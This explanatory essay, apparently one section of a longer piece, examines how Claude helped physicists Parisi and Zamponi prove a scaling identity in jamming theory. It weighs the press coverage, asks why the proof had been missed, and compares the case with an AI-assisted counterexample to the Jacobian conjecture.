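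In *L'AI dimostra un teorema. Ma è il matematico a spiegare perché funziona* (2026), the biologist Enrico Bucci suggests why a language model might be good at finding such steps. A language model continues a text using patterns it learned in training. In mathematics, the continuation may be a change of variable, an intermediate lemma or a test function. If a new problem resembles a familiar family of problems, the model can propose a step that is routine in that family but that nobody has tried on the new problem.

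Bucci's explanation fits what happened, since mathematicians who work on differential equations routinely use test functions. But it would fit almost any proof that combines known methods, so the jamming case only weakly supports it. It also doesn't explain why the model used this function rather than one of the many others.

Bucci adds that people can check a plausible mathematical proposal line by line, and that the strictest check is to translate it into a formal language and have a computer verify it. Parisi and Zamponi describe only their own checking, which is probably enough for a calculation as short as the one with the test function.

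### The lower bound

Parisi and Zamponi don't say where the inconsistencies in the early version were. One possibility is the lower bound, which is that f never drops below zero.

The paper has a short subsection called "Failure of the analogous lower-bound argument". Physicists don't usually devote a subsection to an argument that failed, so it may be left over from a mistaken attempt. But it could just as well be a warning to readers who expect the upper-bound argument to work for the lower bound too.

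The published lower bound comes from the fuller equations that hold before one zooms in on the strip around h = 0. Deriving it meant deciding to return to those equations and then recognising a Fisher–KPP equation in the result. The paper credits Opus 4.7 with essentially the whole derivation but doesn't say who took either of these steps.

This route made the proof longer than necessary, and the paper doesn't include the shorter argument that uses only J. So the conversation ended with a complete strategy for the proof, though this step could have been simpler.

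One mistake got through all the checking, the false statement that the equation for J has a whole family of solutions. Claude wrote the draft and the physicists edited it, so either could have introduced the mistake. Missing it is understandable because the conclusion doesn't depend on it, but it shows that the physicists' checking didn't guarantee that every sentence in the paper was correct.

### How much Claude did by itself

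The published accounts seem to disagree about how much help Claude needed. Parisi and Zamponi write that Opus 4.7 "essentially derived the proof by itself, with minimal supervision from us". *Claude hilft Nobelpreisträger, zwölf Jahre altes Physikrätsel zu lösen* (Hochwarth, 2026) instead emphasises the physicists' strict checking. Other reports mention several rounds of revision.

The description in the paper seems accurate for the test function and the two cancellations. Zamponi credits the AI with the "core intuition", and no hint from the physicists pointing to f(1 − f) appears in any of the accounts. For this part, the physicists set the problem, supplied the equations and the stability condition, and checked the result. Their contribution wasn't trivial, since the condition D = 2N took a good deal of work in 2014 and the calculation proves nothing about a + b without it.

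It's harder to judge whether "minimal supervision" describes the work on the lower bound. The paper doesn't say who chose the route through the fuller equations, or whether the inconsistencies the physicists pointed out concerned this step. It does say that the model corrected those inconsistencies by itself, so the phrase may fit here as well.

The rounds of revision concern the errors and the text. Descriptions of the errors get harsher the further they are from the authors. Parisi and Zamponi mention "some inconsistencies", and Physics World reports "minor mathematical errors". InternetUA's *ШІ допоміг закрити наукову суперечку, що тривала понад 10 років* (2026) describes many gross errors in the first version. InternetUA retold a Ukrainian report of a Gizmodo article, so the authors' wording deserves more weight.

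The two descriptions might even refer to the same mistakes. A wrong sign, for example, is minor in that it's easy to correct, but serious if the corrected argument no longer proves anything. Zamponi found the core idea correct on first reading, so it didn't have this problem.

For the jamming paper, the physicists helped Claude with the proof, and Claude wrote the first draft of the explanation. The work was less neatly divided than in the headline of Bucci's column, where the AI proves the theorem and the mathematician explains why it works.

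Avico counts Claude as the third member of a trio, but the paper has two authors. They name the models in the abstract and state that they verified the proof themselves. In September, Park and Talagrand (2026) handled a similar situation differently. *AI's solution of Conjecture 9.1* explains a proof of one of Talagrand's own conjectures, which they call very beautiful. They state that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs entirely, claim no credit for them, and don't intend to publish the write-up in a journal.

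A statement like that would have been nearly right for the page with the test function, but too strong for the jamming proof as a whole, because the physicists found errors in the argument and edited the text.

### What one case can show

This one conversation is enough to show that a language model can find the central step of a proof that experts in the field had failed to find for more than a decade. Before the proof, someone could reasonably have doubted that a model would do more than write code and tidy up the algebra. The model also made mistakes in working out a correct idea, but could correct them once someone pointed them out.

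The record doesn't show how often Claude succeeds when physicists give it an open problem. Estimating that would require knowing how many such problems they have given it and how many of those attempts failed. The paper doesn't mention whether Parisi had tried other problems first. Failed attempts rarely lead to a paper or a news story, so the published cases are bound to look better than the average attempt.

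Reporters do cover AI failures, usually when people succeed afterwards. *UVA Mathematicians Surpass AI in Breakthrough Discovery* (Bahorsky) describes how three mathematicians disproved a widely held assumption about Schubert polynomials, a family of polynomials studied in algebraic combinatorics. That problem was also about ten years old, and AI tools had fallen short on it. We can't infer a success rate of one half from these two stories, because reporters chose both for being surprising.

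The record also doesn't show whether another model would have found the proof. Parisi and Zamponi report using only Anthropic's models. A fair comparison would give several models the same equations and the same request, many times each, in fresh conversations. Only some of the runs should include the numerical work. This comparison has become harder since June 2026, because the training data of newer models may include the published proof. Opus 4.7 could still be tested fairly if it had no internet access.

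Zamponi guessed that a full-time specialist in differential equations might have spotted the solution. Nobody tested this by giving the equations to a group of such specialists and timing them. Two physicists who were used to working differently didn't find the solution, but that is not much evidence against his guess.

### Adding spheres at random

Zamponi has since used AI on a second problem about spheres, with a very different division of labour. The problem concerns random sequential addition, a procedure that places spheres one at a time at random positions. A sphere is rejected if it would overlap one already placed; otherwise it stays in that position permanently.

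The one-dimensional version is like parking cars of equal length at random along a kerb. The cars fill about three quarters of the kerb by the time no gap is long enough for another. Parked cars don't move, even though closing the gaps would make room for more.

Random sequential addition also differs from jamming, in which the spheres keep rearranging until the whole packing locks. It ends when no more spheres fit, which physicists call saturation, and the packing needn't be rigid. Zamponi is studying this process for hyperspheres, which are spheres in more than three dimensions. Hypersphere packings are used in error-correcting codes, where each sphere surrounds one message so that it can be told apart from the others even after some noise.

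Here the AI greatly speeds up writing and optimising code, but Zamponi told Live Science that he has had to provide "the vast majority of the conceptual ideas". He concludes that human guidance is still indispensable, at least in this case.

One possible explanation is the type of problem. For jamming, the physicists knew the equations and the answer, and lacked only the argument connecting them. In a project that still needs its main concepts, a model has a much less definite goal and cannot check its result against a single known equation.

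But the two projects differ in other ways too. Different people may have written the prompts, since Parisi started the conversation about jamming, while Zamponi describes his own work on the second problem. The second project was still under way when Zamponi described it in July and August 2026.

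## Why the answer was called simple, and why it had been missed

Parisi and Zamponi end their paper by asking why they hadn't seen the proof themselves, and say this is difficult to answer. They had been looking for a deep, direct relation between the functions p₁ and J, and neglected "the conceptually simple case (hard to see due to the many algebraic cancellations)". News reports took the idea of a simple answer from the paper, but mostly left out that the cancellations made it hard to see.

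### From the paper to the headlines

When the journal published the paper on 1 July 2026, Zamponi said in a press statement, "The answer was right there, and we simply hadn't seen it." Lee (2026) quoted this the same day in *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say*, an article for the technology site Gizmodo. Lee called the resolution "surprisingly simple" and, in the subheading, described the approach as "too simple". The article also quotes the words "conceptually simple case" from the paper, but leaves out the bracketed text that follows them.

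According to the paper, the answer stayed hidden because anyone who took this route had to get through a lot of algebra before it produced a result. Leaving out the words in brackets nearly reverses this explanation, since an approach that is "too simple" sounds like one that experts overlook because it offers no difficulty.

On 16 July, Live Science described the solution as "hidden directly within the equations themselves", though it didn't call the proof simple. On 7 August, Physics World quoted Zamponi again, who said the physicists had spent years looking for something complicated, such as a "deeply hidden structural symmetry", and had learned from Claude that the solution was "far simpler".

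In some of the coverage, "simple" describes the relation rather than its proof. The press statement has the phrase "apparent simplicity" for a + b = 1, and Hochwarth opens by saying that a plain mathematical relation can occupy researchers for a long time. The length of a formula is a poor guide to the length of its proof. Fermat's last theorem fits on one line, and Andrew Wiles needed more than a hundred pages to prove it.

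### What was simple about the proof

People may call a proof simple because it has few steps, uses only elementary tools, doesn't require new physics, or is easy to check. The calculation with the test function is simple in all four ways.

The published argument that K isn't zero is longer and less elementary. Two expert readers missed a false statement in it, so it can't have been very easy to check. The published proof as a whole is clearly simple only in that it uses no new physics.

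The answer settled the identity without supplying any new concepts, which is probably what surprised the physicists most. Zamponi told Live Science that the agreement with Wyart's mechanical theory had suggested a need for "entirely new physical concepts", which would both link the two theories and explain the identity. In the press statement, he said they had hoped for "some new understanding of the equations", so the answer must also have been slightly disappointing.

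The proof's simplicity doesn't mean it was easy to find, even if "the answer was right there." Trying one combination on a four-digit lock takes a second or two, but finding the right one can take 10,000 tries.

### Where the reports were inaccurate

Lee's headline and the one in Live Science both describe the problem as decades old, but it was less than thirteen years old. Lee's article also dates the two physicists' stalemate to "a couple years ago", which is much too late. Hochwarth's headline correctly gives the age as twelve years.

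The physicists were trying to prove one relation between exponents, but Lee also describes them as trying to solve "the jamming problem", as if jamming were a single puzzle.

According to Live Science, the physicists "didn't need any external physical assumptions". This is accurate for the last part of the derivation, from the equations near jamming to the identity. But those equations already contain assumptions about the material and the form of the solution, and the proof takes them as given. In Physics World, Zamponi called the infinite-dimensional theory "mathematically rigorous" and contrasted it with Wyart's, which relies on some assumptions. In the paper, however, he and Parisi write that a fully rigorous construction of the theory is beyond their scope.

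The press statement's claim that "no one could explain why it was true" is also too strong. Wyart had given a mechanical reason for the relation, and in 2017 Parisi, Zamponi and others had derived it for the perceptron, a single-neuron problem with the same exponents.

That derivation approaches jamming from the other side, where the constraints can't all be satisfied (for spheres, this would mean squeezing them until they overlap). There, the jamming solution holds only up to some level y* of the hierarchy, and a more ordinary solution takes over beyond it. Both y* and a quantity χ, the size of the innermost cages per unit of temperature, grow without limit as the system gets closer to jamming. There are two ways to work out how they are related:

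- The two solutions have to join at y*. This requires χ, multiplied by the height and the width of P in the narrow strip, to be of order one. In the notation for hard spheres, the height is y*^a and the width y*^(−b), so χ ~ y*^(b−a).
- The pressure is proportional to 1/χ². The jamming solution gives it as 1/(χ y*^c), so χ ~ y*^c.

Both can be right only if b − a = c, which is the identity.

Most physicists would accept this as a derivation, but it depends on how two approximate solutions join and on a result for the pressure that has no counterpart in the scaling equations. So it doesn't explain why those equations produce the identity by themselves. The physicists knew this in 2017 and wrote that a direct proof must in principle be possible. Neither the 2026 paper nor the news reports mention the earlier derivation, which makes the gap in knowledge before the proof look somewhat larger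 than it was.

### Two explanations that don't explain the delay

The missing step was short partly because the hard work was already done. Charbonneau and colleagues went through nearly two hundred numbered equations before they arrived at the condition D = 2N, which the proof needs, so "simple" describes only the last step of a very long calculation.

This explains the length of the proof well, but it makes the delay harder to understand, because everything the main calculation needs had been available since 2013 in a single section of one paper.

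Knowing the target result may have helped Claude a great deal, but it can't explain why people missed the proof either. Claude knew that a + b should be 1 and that D equals 2N, and could have worked backwards from there to the test function. Any reader of the 2014 paper could have done the same.

An explanation of the delay has to name something that kept people away from this route. The best evidence about that is another sentence from the closing remark of the 2026 paper: "We have not even tried to use this approach." If this is accurate, the physicists didn't start the calculation and get lost in it. They never started. (This is what two of the five authors of the 2014 theory remember about a period of twelve years. The accounts don't include the other three.)

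### The cancellations

The physicists therefore can't have given up partway through the algebra, but they could still have been put off before starting, because the cancellations were hard to foresee. Experienced theorists choose a method by guessing roughly what it will produce. Here they would have expected long algebra with high derivatives of J, and seen nothing to suggest that it would simplify. Someone could reject such a plan in half a minute without writing anything down, and years later would truthfully say that they had never tried it.

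The remark in brackets suggests that Parisi and Zamponi have something like this in mind. But their recollection isn't enough to tell whether they quickly rejected the idea or never had it.

### Unfamiliar tools

Another obstacle may have been the physicists' training. Zamponi said that a pure mathematician might have spotted the solution, and he told Live Science that Claude gave the physicists access to mathematical training and formal skills "that lay just outside our usual domain".

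Multiplying a linear equation by a test function is one of the first things a specialist in differential equations would try, while a theoretical physicist may be more inclined to look for a symmetry or an exact solution.

Charbonneau and colleagues had already used the same technique in their 2014 paper, but described it differently. To derive the condition for marginal stability, they took an integral over h that contained P and another function, differentiated it with respect to the level y, and substituted the equations for both functions. Simplifying the result requires integration by parts. They followed this procedure twice, first finding an integral with the same value at every level and then the condition that becomes D = 2N in the strip.

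Doing it a third time proves the identity. The functions F, γ and u are those of the Fisher–KPP equation behind the lower bound on f. Write P̃ for e^h P. Its equation is

∂P̃/∂y = −(γ̇/2y) P̃″ + γ̇ (P̃u′)′

and the equation for F is

∂F/∂y = (γ̇/2y) F″ + γ̇ u′F′ + (γ̇/γ) F(1 − F)

Now differentiate ∫P̃F dh with respect to y and integrate by parts. The first term on the right of one equation cancels the first term of the other, and the terms with u′ cancel too. This leaves

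d/dy ∫ P̃F dh = (γ̇/γ) ∫ P̃F(1 − F) dh

Marginal stability, in its original form, means that ∫P̃F² dh has the same value at every level. Subtracting it from the integral on the left therefore doesn't change the derivative. If M(y) stands for ∫P̃F(1 − F) dh, the result is

dM/dy = (γ̇/γ) M

So M and γ always change by the same percentage, which means that M is proportional to γ. At large y, γ falls as y^(−c). M gets its value from the strip, where P has height y^a and width y^(−b), so M is K times y^(a−b), up to a constant. If K isn't zero, the two powers must agree:

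a − b = −c

With b = (1 + c)/2, this gives a + b = 1.

This version takes only a few lines and needs neither N nor D. It is closely related to the published proof, because both rely on the same cancellations and on K being nonzero.

The shortcut is easy to find once someone knows that f(1 − f) is important, so its simplicity doesn't show that the physicists should have found it in 2014. They seem to have had the tools, since they had applied the same operation to the integral of P̃F², but they lacked a reason to apply it to the integral of P̃F. A specialist in differential equations might have done so out of habit, which would be a milder version of Zamponi's explanation.

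### Looking for something deeper

Parisi and Zamponi's own explanation is that they expected a hidden structure. This explanation has the best evidence, because some of that evidence predates the proof. In the conclusions of the 2014 paper, Charbonneau and colleagues wrote that their approach and Wyart's seemed to be "intimately related", and that it would be extremely interesting to make the connection more explicit.

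The expectation was sensible because the two theories start from different kinds of stability and arrive at the same relations, and agreements like that often have a common cause. A simple piece of algebra would have seemed too minor to explain the agreement.

Such an expectation can also keep people searching for a long time. If someone guesses a formula connecting p₁ to J and finds that it doesn't satisfy the equations, they have ruled out only that formula. They can always try another, and they can't tell from the failures when to change approach.

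The accounts don't quite agree on what the physicists were looking for. In the paper it is a relation between p₁ and J, in Physics World a hidden symmetry, and in Live Science new physical concepts. These may be three descriptions of one search, or they may come from several half-remembered attempts.

The physicists also had hints that the answer was in the algebra. In 2017 they expected a direct proof from the equations, and they had found that a + b = 1 still held for an unphysical p₁ that changes sign. Both hints count against the idea that only new physics could explain the identity, though they don't rule out a deep relation between p₁ and J, since that would be a property of the equations too.

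The expectation of a "deeper structure" wasn't entirely wrong, and the phrase is a fair description of the proportionality between M and γ. This exact relation holds at every level of the hierarchy, from the largest clusters to the innermost ones, and near jamming it reduces to the identity. The identity isn't the direct link between p₁ and J that the physicists had in mind, because it concerns an integral and doesn't relate the two functions at a particular t.

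### A less dramatic possibility

The physicists may not have spent much time on the problem. By 2014 the identity was beyond reasonable doubt, and anyone who needed it for another calculation could use it without a proof. Charbonneau and colleagues ended their paper with a list of at least nine directions for further research. They mentioned the missing proof in the first, but they called the dynamics of systems out of equilibrium the "most important point".

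Zamponi's statements don't fit this very well. He told Live Science that they were "quite bothered" by the missing proof, and told Physics World that they had spent years looking for it. But "years" could mean steady work or occasional attempts, and none of the accounts specifies how much time they spent.

These explanations are compatible. The expectation of something deeper explains which methods the physicists tried, a low priority would explain why they tried so few, and the long algebra would explain why the right method didn't look promising at a glance. The published accounts don't show how much each contributed. Notes or emails from 2013 and 2014 could, if they survive, because they would show whether anyone wrote down a test function. It might also help to give the equations to physicists who haven't seen the proof and tell half of them that no new physics is needed. If that half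 did much better, the expectation of hidden structure was probably a large part of the obstacle.

### What a language model does differently

Bucci argues that mathematics suits language models because its statements can pass through increasingly strict checks. In mathematics, unlike in ordinary prose, a plausible continuation of a text can become a proof if it is correct. A model can therefore be useful in the exploratory phase without measurements or information about the outside world. The prompt and the equations limit what it can sensibly propose, and the checks remove most errors.

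Speed helps to explain the contrast between Claude and the physicists. A physicist who tries an unpromising method may lose an afternoon, so it's reasonable to be selective. A model can work through a page of algebra in minutes, and little is lost if it leads nowhere, so the long calculation before the cancellations is much less of a deterrent.

Bucci's argument is about language models in general, and he doesn't present evidence that Claude worked this way on the jamming problem. A model also picks up expectations from the human writing it learned from, and could be just as inclined as people are to look for a symmetry where others have looked for one.

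Lee cites an earlier interview in which the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin said AI is good at searching the literature and finding patterns people might have missed, but quotes no one on how Claude found this proof. Zamponi thinks it doesn't matter whether Claude matched patterns or did something closer to creative work, since the physicists "could not see the path forward, and Claude did".

That attitude is reasonable for someone who wants a proof of a + b = 1, but how Claude found the proof still matters to someone who wants to know why it took so long. If Claude reproduced a routine from the literature on differential equations, then the physicists were held up mainly because this routine didn't occur to them. If Claude tried many test functions and kept the one that worked, the obstacle was the effort of trying them. For the next problem of this kind, the first case would suggest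 asking a specialist, and the second would suggest spending more time on methods that look unpromising.

### Another answer that was easy to check

Less than three weeks after the jamming paper appeared in the journal, another AI result attracted attention for being much easier to check than to find. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps given by polynomials, such as one that turns three numbers into three others. The Jacobian determinant of such a map describes how much it stretches volumes near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, one can undo the map in a small region around any point. According to the conjecture, one can then undo it everywhere, so no two points end up in the same place.

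Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on 20 July 2026. Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day.

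The map takes (z₁, z₂, z₃) to three polynomials, of which the first is

(1 + z₁z₂)³ z₃ + z₂² (1 + z₁z₂)(4 + 3z₁z₂)

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For the second point, 1 + z₁z₂ is −1/2, so the first polynomial equals −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

Terence Tao worked through the example in a post on the blog What's new, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He wrote that at first sight it looks like a "massive miracle". The determinant of a map of degree seven in three variables can have degree up to 18, so 1,329 coefficients have to vanish for it to be constant. (The post has 1,299, apparently an arithmetic slip.) Three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would be very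 unlikely to find such a map.

Mathematicians later found a reason for most of the cancellation. The map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three starting points lead to the same cubic. But when the factors change only slightly, it is still clear which one was chosen, so one can undo the map locally.

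In both cases, terms cancel for no visible reason until someone finds a better way to write the problem. In the jamming problem, they cancel because P and F drift at the same rate. Tao still has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of one step in the Jacobian example.

Parisi and Zamponi, however, asked for a proof of something they already knew to be true to five decimals, while someone looking for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture couldn't know whether there was one. Knowing the result in advance may have made the jamming proof easier to find, but the Jacobian example suggests that a model can sometimes find a well-hidden answer even when nobody knows beforehand that it exists.
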